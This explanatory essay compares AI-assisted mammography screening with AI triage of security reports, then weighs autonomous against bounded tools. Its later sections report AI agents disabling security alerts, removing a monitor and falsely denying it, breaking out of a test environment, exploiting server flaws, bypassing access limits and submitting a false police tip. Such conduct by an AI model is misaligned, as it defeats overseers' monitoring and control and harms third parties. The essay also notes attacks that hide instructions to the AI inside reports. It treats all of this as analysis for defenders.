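There is little evidence that AI saves drug reviewers time, but a large randomised trial has tested whether it saves time for radiologists who read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and almost all women screened are healthy. Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial used an AI risk score to choose which mammograms a second radiologist would read.

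### How the trial worked

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes screening in which a commercial program called Transpara gave each woman's images a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but had to finish reading the images before switching on the marks. They then decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

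The researchers used Transpara within set limits. They decided in advance what each score would lead to, and at least one person still looked at every image. When the program failed to produce a score, as it did for 368 women, the radiologists followed the normal procedure.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to reading by two radiologists without AI. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to choose which group to read for. The last two rows of the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), which gives the final results after at least two years of follow-up.

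| Result | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. They referred about as many difficult cases to a joint meeting as before, so the work did not move elsewhere. Nobody measured the time saved, but *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. At that speed, the full trial saved about 970 hours, or roughly six months of one radiologist's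 work.

### Why cancers between screenings matter most

Finding more cancers does not prove that the new procedure is safe. Some of the extra cancers may grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and a count of detected cancers leaves out any that a single reader missed. Those missed cancers, called interval cancers, come to light when a woman develops symptoms before her next screening. They usually have a worse outlook than cancers found at screening. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. If removing the second reader had caused many cancers to be missed, the interval cancer rate should have risen.

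The interval-cancer rate did not rise with AI. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The results are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the procedure narrowly passed. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast* presents the result as a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

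The trial is strong evidence, but only for the procedure and setting it tested. Radiologists at a single Swedish unit, most of them very experienced, read all the images with the same AI program, and the images all came from one type of X-ray machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary treatment.

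### Automation bias

People who work with an automated adviser sometimes accept its answer when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested for it by giving 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on a standard scale, along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

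| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The effect is probably smaller in a real clinic, because no patient was at risk in the experiment and, as Sánchez points out, a system in clinical use would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40. The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without one.

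A smaller experiment from July 2026 did include that comparison. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged 60 cases without help and judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For cancers the tool failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. For healthy women whose images the tool wrongly marked, the readers did better with the tool than without it. They could examine a wrong mark and dismiss it, but when the tool missed a cancer, there was no mark to check. The researchers had chosen many cases that the tool got wrong, so these figures also exaggerate the effect in practice.

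Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, received advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained planted errors reasoned less accurately. Because every doctor had been trained, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

The MASAI radiologists often overrode the program. They were told to recall any woman whose images it ranked in the riskiest 1%, unless the warning was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women, according to Hernström and colleagues.

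### Missing what is rare

Reviewers also tend to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It matters in jobs such as cancer screening and airport baggage checks, where well below 1% of items contain something to find, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured the effect of cancer's rarity on how often radiologists miss it. Over nine months at a large American hospital, they added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists. They added them slowly enough that only about 1% of the images the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half the images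 showed cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers.

The six readers also raised somewhat more false alarms in that session, though the difference could be due to chance. This fits the usual explanation that people want stronger evidence before reporting something they rarely see. One weakness of the comparison is that the readers knew the later session was a test. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should, if anything, try harder when they believe real patients depend on them.

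Lång and colleagues tried to use this effect in MASAI by showing radiologists the AI's score. They hoped this would make radiologists more alert to cancer in high-risk images and less prone to false alarms in low-risk ones. In the first 80,000 women, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 women who scored 10, but only one for about every 5,000 who scored 7 or less. A cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who expects to find nothing and may miss it. The interval cancer results suggest that the gains at least balanced such losses.

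### Do people lose skill when AI helps them?

Lång and colleagues warned that doctors might rely on AI more over time if it proved safe. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) gave the first direct evidence that such reliance could weaken doctors' own ability. The study covered 19 doctors experienced in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI that highlights polyps, but switched it off on some days. Before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

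The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* quotes Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, who cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. For example, the patients were slightly younger after the change, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline.

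Workload is harder to rule out. The doctors did 1,382 examinations in the later period, with and without AI, which was 74% more than before, even excluding the first 100 at each centre. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully for reasons unrelated to skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors found more while they had AI, but showed no clear gain or loss afterwards.

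The Norwegian results suggest that a decline as large as the Polish one is unlikely among experienced doctors, but they don't rule out a small one. The Norwegian count also left out the smallest polyps, so the two studies didn't measure the same thing. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, but it studied only six doctors. Loss of skill is therefore a reasonable worry that a security team should watch for, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it is common or lasting.

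### What this suggests for security triage

An AI filter that removes false reports could help reviewers by giving them less to read and by making real vulnerabilities less rare in what remains. Suppose a scan returns 5,000 findings, of which 50 are vulnerabilities. If reviewers miss 30% of them, as the radiologists did when cancer was rare, they will find 35. Now suppose a filter passes on only 90 findings, 45 of them vulnerabilities. With a miss rate of 12%, the reviewers will find about 40, even though the filter discarded five. The filter could discard about a fifth of the vulnerabilities before the team found fewer than it would without the filter. Security reviewers may not have the same miss rates as radiologists, so a team would need to measure its own.

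In MASAI, a person still read every image, so the trial did not test a filter of this kind. A closer equivalent to the trial would be for one member of a security team to read every report and for the AI score to decide whether a colleague read it too. That could at most halve the work, and it would save no work for a project with only one reviewer. Reports to curl more than quadrupled within about two years. A team facing that kind of growth would need AI to discard some reports unread, which is riskier than anything in the trial.

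The form of the AI's answer probably matters too. On mammograms, the program marks a spot that a radiologist can inspect in seconds. Sánchez contrasts this with a trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests, as an untested explanation, that checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a vulnerability report, the reproducer is like the mark on the image, and the long explanation is like the written diagnosis. A reviewer can limit automation bias by running the reproducer before reading the AI's verdict, much as the MASAI radiologists read each image before switching on the marks.

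### When approval becomes a formality

If a tool is almost always right, reviewers have to look for rare mistakes. A person reviewing 100 AI-written patches at 22 minutes each, about the time each reviewer took in the 2025 experiment with repair agents, would need nearly 37 hours.

| | Today's example | With much better tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches in 100 | 38 | 1 |
| Share of wrong patches the reviewer misses | 12% | 30% |
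| Wrong patches that get through, on average | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| Reviewing time for each wrong patch caught | 1.1 hours | 52 hours |

The better tools are safer because far fewer wrong patches get through. But a reviewer who sees a mistake less than once a week will find it hard to keep reading closely, and can end up approving patches without checking them. The organisation may still count this as human review and rely on it, even though it has mostly stopped working as a safeguard.

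Sánchez proposes tracking how often people disagree with a tool. Radiologists in the MASAI trial rejected most of the AI's strongest warnings, which is good evidence that they were making their own judgements. A low rate of disagreement, such as that among Claude Code users, is harder to interpret.

Planted mistakes can show whether reviewers are still checking, and Evans and colleagues suggest using their method for routine audits of radiologists. But such tests may not make reviewers more attentive. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two readers.

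### Where the comparison breaks down

Mammograms are much more alike than vulnerability reports. Every woman in MASAI had the same standard views from the same type of machine, and the radiologists always answered the same question. The AI's developers had more than 200,000 earlier examinations for training and testing. A security team receives reports about different kinds of flaw in different parts of a program, and whether a bug is a vulnerability can depend on how other people use the software. Screening programmes also invite women on a schedule, so reducing the work of reading mammograms doesn't bring in thousands more the next week.

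Doctors eventually learn of most of their mistakes. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and Sweden's cancer registry records the cancers that screening missed. Nobody keeps such a register for vulnerabilities. A flaw that a reviewer dismissed may stay in the code for years, and attackers who find it have good reason to keep it secret. The curl project comes closest to providing such a record because it publishes the reports it rejects, so someone could count how many later turned out to describe real vulnerabilities.

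Nobody designs a mammogram to deceive its reader, which is the most important difference between breast-cancer screening and security review. A filter that misses 1% of cancers this year will miss roughly 1% next year if the women and the machines stay the same. But an attacker can test versions of malicious code against the same AI model until one passes, then submit only that version. An attacker can also send many plausible false reports to keep reviewers busy, or hide instructions to the AI in a report's text. A filter's average error rate on ordinary reports is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a report or code change from someone trying to get past it.

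## Does relieving the limit require autonomous tools?

Defenders have a reason to keep people in the process, because an attacker could prepare a code change that slips past an AI filter. But attackers can also run AI agents that act without human approval, and some people conclude that defenders will have to do the same.

### The case for letting tools act

One argument for autonomous tools is that human review makes defenders too slow to stop attacks. An attacker's agents can find a flaw, write an exploit and use it without pausing, while a defender who reads every finding and approves every patch adds hours or days to each fix.

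Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the general argument. It responds to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested that even extremely capable AI could remain a tool. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve a goal, but the tool shows the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought developers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, and so could choose to leave out the action.

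Gwern replies that users will want the second step, partly because of Amdahl's law. If a human overseer accounts for half the time needed to make a trading decision, improving the program can at most double the speed. The gain from removing the overseer grows as the program improves, so a firm may switch to full automation even if the software is worse than a person in some respects.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A program that can choose what to examine next, which experiment to run and when to stop needs less data and computation than one that works only with what people give it. An agent can act as a tool by only answering questions, so in principle it should never perform worse than a tool.

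Human checking may not make a tool safe either, according to Gwern, because people check less as they come to trust the tool. In chess, people eventually added little. Players in contests between human-computer teams once improved on the program by choosing among its suggested moves, but from about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

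In computer security, Clinton has argued for faster reviews and Madhavapeddy for faster releases. Neither argument requires removing people, because a shorter review queue would also save time.

Gwern's point about intelligence is also a weak argument for autonomy on live systems. A security agent can build a program on an isolated machine, attack it and choose the next test based on the result. This gives it most of the benefit of acting without putting users at risk. Speed is a stronger reason to let it act on live systems.

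### The case for bounded tools

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to develop powerful AI that doesn't act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, without having goals of its own. To keep it from becoming an agent, they suggest training it towards an objective that doesn't depend on its effects in the real world, and restricting it to hypothetical questions.

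One proposed use of the Scientist AI is to check other AI systems' planned actions. It would estimate the chance that an action will cause harm, and the operator's software would block the action if the estimate was too high. This check could run much faster than human review. In 2025 the Scientist AI was a research proposal with no record of judging real patches.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) expects highly capable AI to consist of many separate services, a model he calls comprehensive AI services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, one service might check a single vulnerability report and stop, and another might draft a patch. The model also allows for agents. In a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018),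 Drexler described them as useful products that a technology base can provide but that are not central to it.

Practitioners have mostly kept human approval too. curl's maintainers approve every change, and Anthropic requires Claude Security customers to approve every patch. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the company's automatic monitoring can miss problems and recommends "human approval for consequential actions".

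Critics doubt that AI systems will remain tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that training an AI to be more effective also makes it behave more like an agent. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend using itself to carry it out. By that reasoning, a tool told to fix 500 flaws by Friday might well ask for administrator access so that it can apply the fixes itself.

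A defender can refuse that request. The o1 case is harder to dismiss because the model went beyond what its developers intended. It suggests that defenders should enforce a tool's limits with separate software and restricted accounts rather than rely on instructions to the model.

### Ranking, closing and acting

The debate about tools and agents is about who carries out an action, but much of a review team's work is deciding to do nothing. A team can use the same AI model in three ways, and the consequences of the model being wrong are different in each.

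| What the tool does | What people still do | What happens after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks findings | Read them in the suggested order | A serious flaw waits longer |
| Closes findings | Read only what the tool passes on | A real flaw stays open and nobody knows |
| Acts on live systems | Set limits and respond to problems | Something may break, often visibly |

A filter that closes findings is still a bounded tool, since it only returns an answer such as "not a vulnerability". The team delegates the decision when it stops reading the findings the filter rejects. No agent is involved, yet a wrongly closed report can do as much harm as a bad patch. It can also be harder to detect, because a bad patch may crash a machine while a closed report produces no signal.

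Ranking findings can have the same effect as closing the low-ranked ones if the backlog never clears. If new findings keep arriving and reviewers take the most serious first, as in Anthropic's queue, nobody may ever read the ones the model rated low.

Anthropic's search of its own records shows why organisations delegate these decisions anyway. In July 2026, it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across the set in August while assembling material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models.

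Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. A person reading one transcript a minute without a break would need about 900 years to read all 481 million. Some transcripts therefore had to be closed automatically, and Anthropic had to decide how to check those closures.

### When to waive review

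A team deciding whether to let a tool act without approval can compare the risk of a mistake with the risk of waiting. It should waive review if

*p* × *H* < *d* × *t* × *L*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong and *H* is the harm if it is. On the other side, *d* is the daily chance that an attacker exploits the flaw, *t* is the number of days saved by skipping review, and *L* is the loss if an attack succeeds.

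Suppose an AI tool proposes patches for two flaws in a company's software, and a human would need three days to review each patch. These figures are invented.

| | Severe flaw | Minor flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Daily chance of exploitation | 2% | 0.01% |
| Days saved | 3 | 3 |
| Loss if exploited | $2,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss from waiting | $120,000 | $15 |

If each patch has a 4% chance of being wrong and a wrong one would cause a $500,000 outage, the expected cost of skipping review is $20,000 per patch. The company should install the patch for the severe flaw at once and review the one for the minor flaw, since the expected loss from waiting would be only $1,500 even if that review took 300 days.

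#### How reversibility changes the result

The harm from a wrong action depends largely on whether the company can undo the action. The next table holds the chance of error at 4% and varies only the harm.

| Effect of a wrong action | Harm | Expected cost of skipping review | Severe flaw | Minor flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches off a rarely used feature for an hour | $200 | $8 | Waive | Waive |
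| Crashes the first 100 machines, which software then restores | $10,000 | $400 | Waive | Review |
| Crashes every machine, and staff repair them by hand | $500,000 | $20,000 | Waive | Review |
| Deletes records that nobody can restore | $5,000,000 | $200,000 | Review | Review |

A company can therefore make autonomy safer without improving the AI, for example by installing patches in stages. It can also let the tool act first and have a person review the action afterwards. This helps with urgent flaws because the action isn't delayed by review, but it doesn't reduce the workload of an overloaded review team.

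#### Shorter queues weaken the case for autonomy

In the severe case, each day of waiting costs $40,000 on average, so even with a $500,000 outage at stake, review is worth waiting for if it takes less than half a day. In the queueing example, a team that can review 10 reports a day takes an average of half a day to reach a decision when eight reports arrive daily, and two days when 9.5 arrive. The busier team has a reason to waive review that the other lacks, although both use the same tool and face the same attackers. Taking severe flaws first, removing duplicates or adding a reviewer could shorten the wait enough to remove that reason.

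The rule assumes that reviewers catch every wrong action, but if they miss 30%, skipping review adds only 70% of the expected harm. It also leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time, which at $72 an hour exceeds the $15 at stake in the minor flaw. Because the rule compares averages, it gives no extra weight to a loss that would bankrupt the company. An organisation that could suffer such a loss should require a much larger margin.

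### Finding out how often a tool is wrong

The rule depends on *p*, which a team can estimate only by checking a sample of the tool's work. A tool that makes mistakes can still produce a sample without any. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample of 300 therefore puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, after *n* cases without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

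At 22 minutes each, checking 300 patches would take 110 hours. In the example with the deleted records, the check would change the decision, because a 1% error rate lowers the expected cost of skipping review from $200,000 to $50,000, which is less than the cost of waiting. A single mistake in the 300 would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6% and the expected cost to $80,000, which would still justify acting.

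For the minor flaw, a company facing a $500,000 outage would need an error rate below 0.003%. To establish that rate, it would have to check 100,000 cases without finding a mistake, which would take about 37,000 hours. Making the action reversible takes far less work.

Sampling is less informative for a filter that closes findings, because vulnerabilities are rare. In the earlier example, a scan has 5,000 findings, 50 of them vulnerabilities, and a filter discards 4,910. If the team reads 300 of the discarded findings and finds no vulnerabilities, it can be confident that fewer than about 1% of the discarded findings are vulnerabilities. But 1% of 4,910 is 49, so the filter could have discarded almost every vulnerability in the scan.

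A better test is to give the filter 300 vulnerabilities that people have already confirmed and count how many it rejects. The vulnerabilities should be recent or unpublished, since the model may have learned about older ones in training. Anthropic's large scan of transcripts passed a very small test of this kind by finding all four known incidents again. A scan that missed half of all incidents would still have a one-in-16 chance of finding all four.

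#### Attackers can defeat the sample

The rule of three assumes that future cases resemble the ones in the sample. An attacker with access to the same tool can make sure that they don't. Suppose the tool wrongly approves one malicious code change in 1,000. If the results are independent, an attacker who tries 1,000 different versions has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. The attacker then submits only that version, so the tool's error rate on the attacker's submissions is close to 100%, even if it made few errors on the sample.

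Checking a larger sample doesn't solve this. The estimate is more reliable when attackers have little control over the tool's input, as with a patch that a company's own model wrote from a verified reproducer. It is least reliable for reports and code from strangers, which make up most of what open-source maintainers review. A team also has to start a new sample when it changes models, because the old results came from a different tool.

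### What agents with wide permissions have done

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its coding agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. The first occurred on October 3, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A user had told an agent not to send messages while it searched the history of Slack, a workplace chat service. Later, while working on a repair, the agent treated that instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team.

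OpenAI discovered the other case on October 6. An agent moving a program to a new system removed its connection to the monitor so that the result would match a reference version. It then falsely told the user it had not removed the monitor. In both cases the agent had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents tried too hard to complete their tasks, but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. It is working to make monitoring harder to disable and developing tests for whether models tend to evade it. The company did not consider these its most severe incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Earlier in the year, its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that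 hosts AI models, without anyone directing them to.

Anthropic published a similar account on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
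- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on which pages Claude could fetch

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the four incidents in its cybersecurity tests. In those tests, the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to real systems.

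One of the October cases began on July 18, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and perform them. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October. The tip had been marked as spam in the site's records and had never reached an investigator.

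Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. The company is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. It has also cut live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Cutting web access doesn't depend on Claude behaving better.

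These cases don't give a value for *p*, because nobody has published how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. The two companies also look for such behaviour and disclose it, so it may happen unnoticed elsewhere. But the cases affect how a defender should estimate *H*. The agents that weakened the monitoring had ordinary coding tasks, and the harm they could do depended on what they had permission to change. An agent that installs patches often needs powerful permissions, sometimes over the software that detects attacks. A defender should base its estimate on the worst action those permissions allow, which may be much worse than installing a faulty patch.

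The false denial also means that reviewers should check the change itself rather than rely on an agent's own account of its work. This is more important with newer models, which are generally harder to oversee than older ones. Automatic monitoring helps, but OpenAI warns developers that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a problem, and that stopping the agent does not undo it.

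### Which steps face real time pressure?

The case for autonomy is strongest when an attacker is already inside a network. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, found attackers passing on their access in 22 seconds, so a person can't approve each response in time. Software can cut an infected laptop off from the network at once, and an administrator can reconnect it within minutes if the software was wrong. Such a mistake usually does little harm, while waiting can do a lot, so under the rule the software should act. Security products have long blocked known threats without waiting for a person's approval. The case is weaker for a machine that controls a pump or keeps a patient alive, because disconnecting it by mistake could do serious harm.

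A patch is urgent when attackers are already exploiting the flaw it fixes, as with the PHP flaws of October 2026. A company can let software install such a patch in stages without giving an AI model any discretion. Most other patches can wait for a person to test them.

Triage of new reports is usually less urgent, although it has the largest backlogs. If the discoverer keeps a finding private, it is safe until someone else discovers the flaw or the finding leaks. AI has raised that risk, but curl closed its inbox for a month without any known emergency. Triage teams need more capacity, which an agent with access to live systems doesn't provide. Better reports and more reviewers can add some. If that isn't enough, teams may have to let a filter close the least promising reports unread. That carries its own risks, but it doesn't require giving the filter permission to change any live system.

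Each merge must wait for a judgement about the code, and faster vulnerability discovery has increased the number of merges. A wrong merge is easy to undo before a release but much harder to undo after users have installed it. A project could reasonably let an agent merge changes into a test version while a person approves each release. That person would still have to read the code carefully before approving it, so the project would save waiting time but little reviewing time.

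One argument for autonomous tools is that human reviewers also make mistakes. If reviewers reject good patches more often than they catch bad ones, removing them might improve the result, as removing humans from human-computer teams eventually did in chess. But chess players could measure when human choices stopped helping because every game has a clear result, whereas a security team often never learns that it dismissed a real flaw. The team can't tell whether removing its reviewers would help until it has tested both them and its tools on cases with known answers.

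The trading comparison has limits too. Trading firms let programs act within strict rules, such as a maximum order size, and can measure the profit or loss almost immediately. Even so, in 2012 a faulty software update cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern uses the case to show why staff struggle to step in when a firm has removed people from the process to gain speed.

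### Does competition push defenders to grant too much autonomy?

Gwern expects pressure towards agents to persist even where laws or fear of disaster slow their adoption. The AI companies' behaviour fits this. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic responded to incidents by slowing some releases and pausing some training, but that neither was stopping. Both companies also sell agents, so they benefit when customers let the agents do more.

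Whether defenders face pressure to keep human review or to waive it depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose a software vendor considers the action that might delete $5 million worth of records, but its customers would bear nine-tenths of that loss. The expected loss from acting without review is $200,000, of which the vendor's share is $20,000. If the vendor would bear the full $120,000 expected loss from waiting for review, it will waive review even though the total expected loss is greater. Making vendors pay for the damage their updates cause would correct this.

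Incentives can also favor delay. An administrator may get more blame for installing a patch that stops the company's email than for waiting and suffering an attack, and will then review more than the rule recommends. Vendors often escape much of the cost of attacks on their customers, which reduces their incentive to act quickly.

Open-source maintainers don't usually compete for customers in the same way, but a tired maintainer with a full queue may start accepting the tool's verdicts without reading the reports. This can happen without anyone deciding that it is acceptable. A team that records which decisions it has delegated and keeps checking a sample of them can at least notice when this happens.
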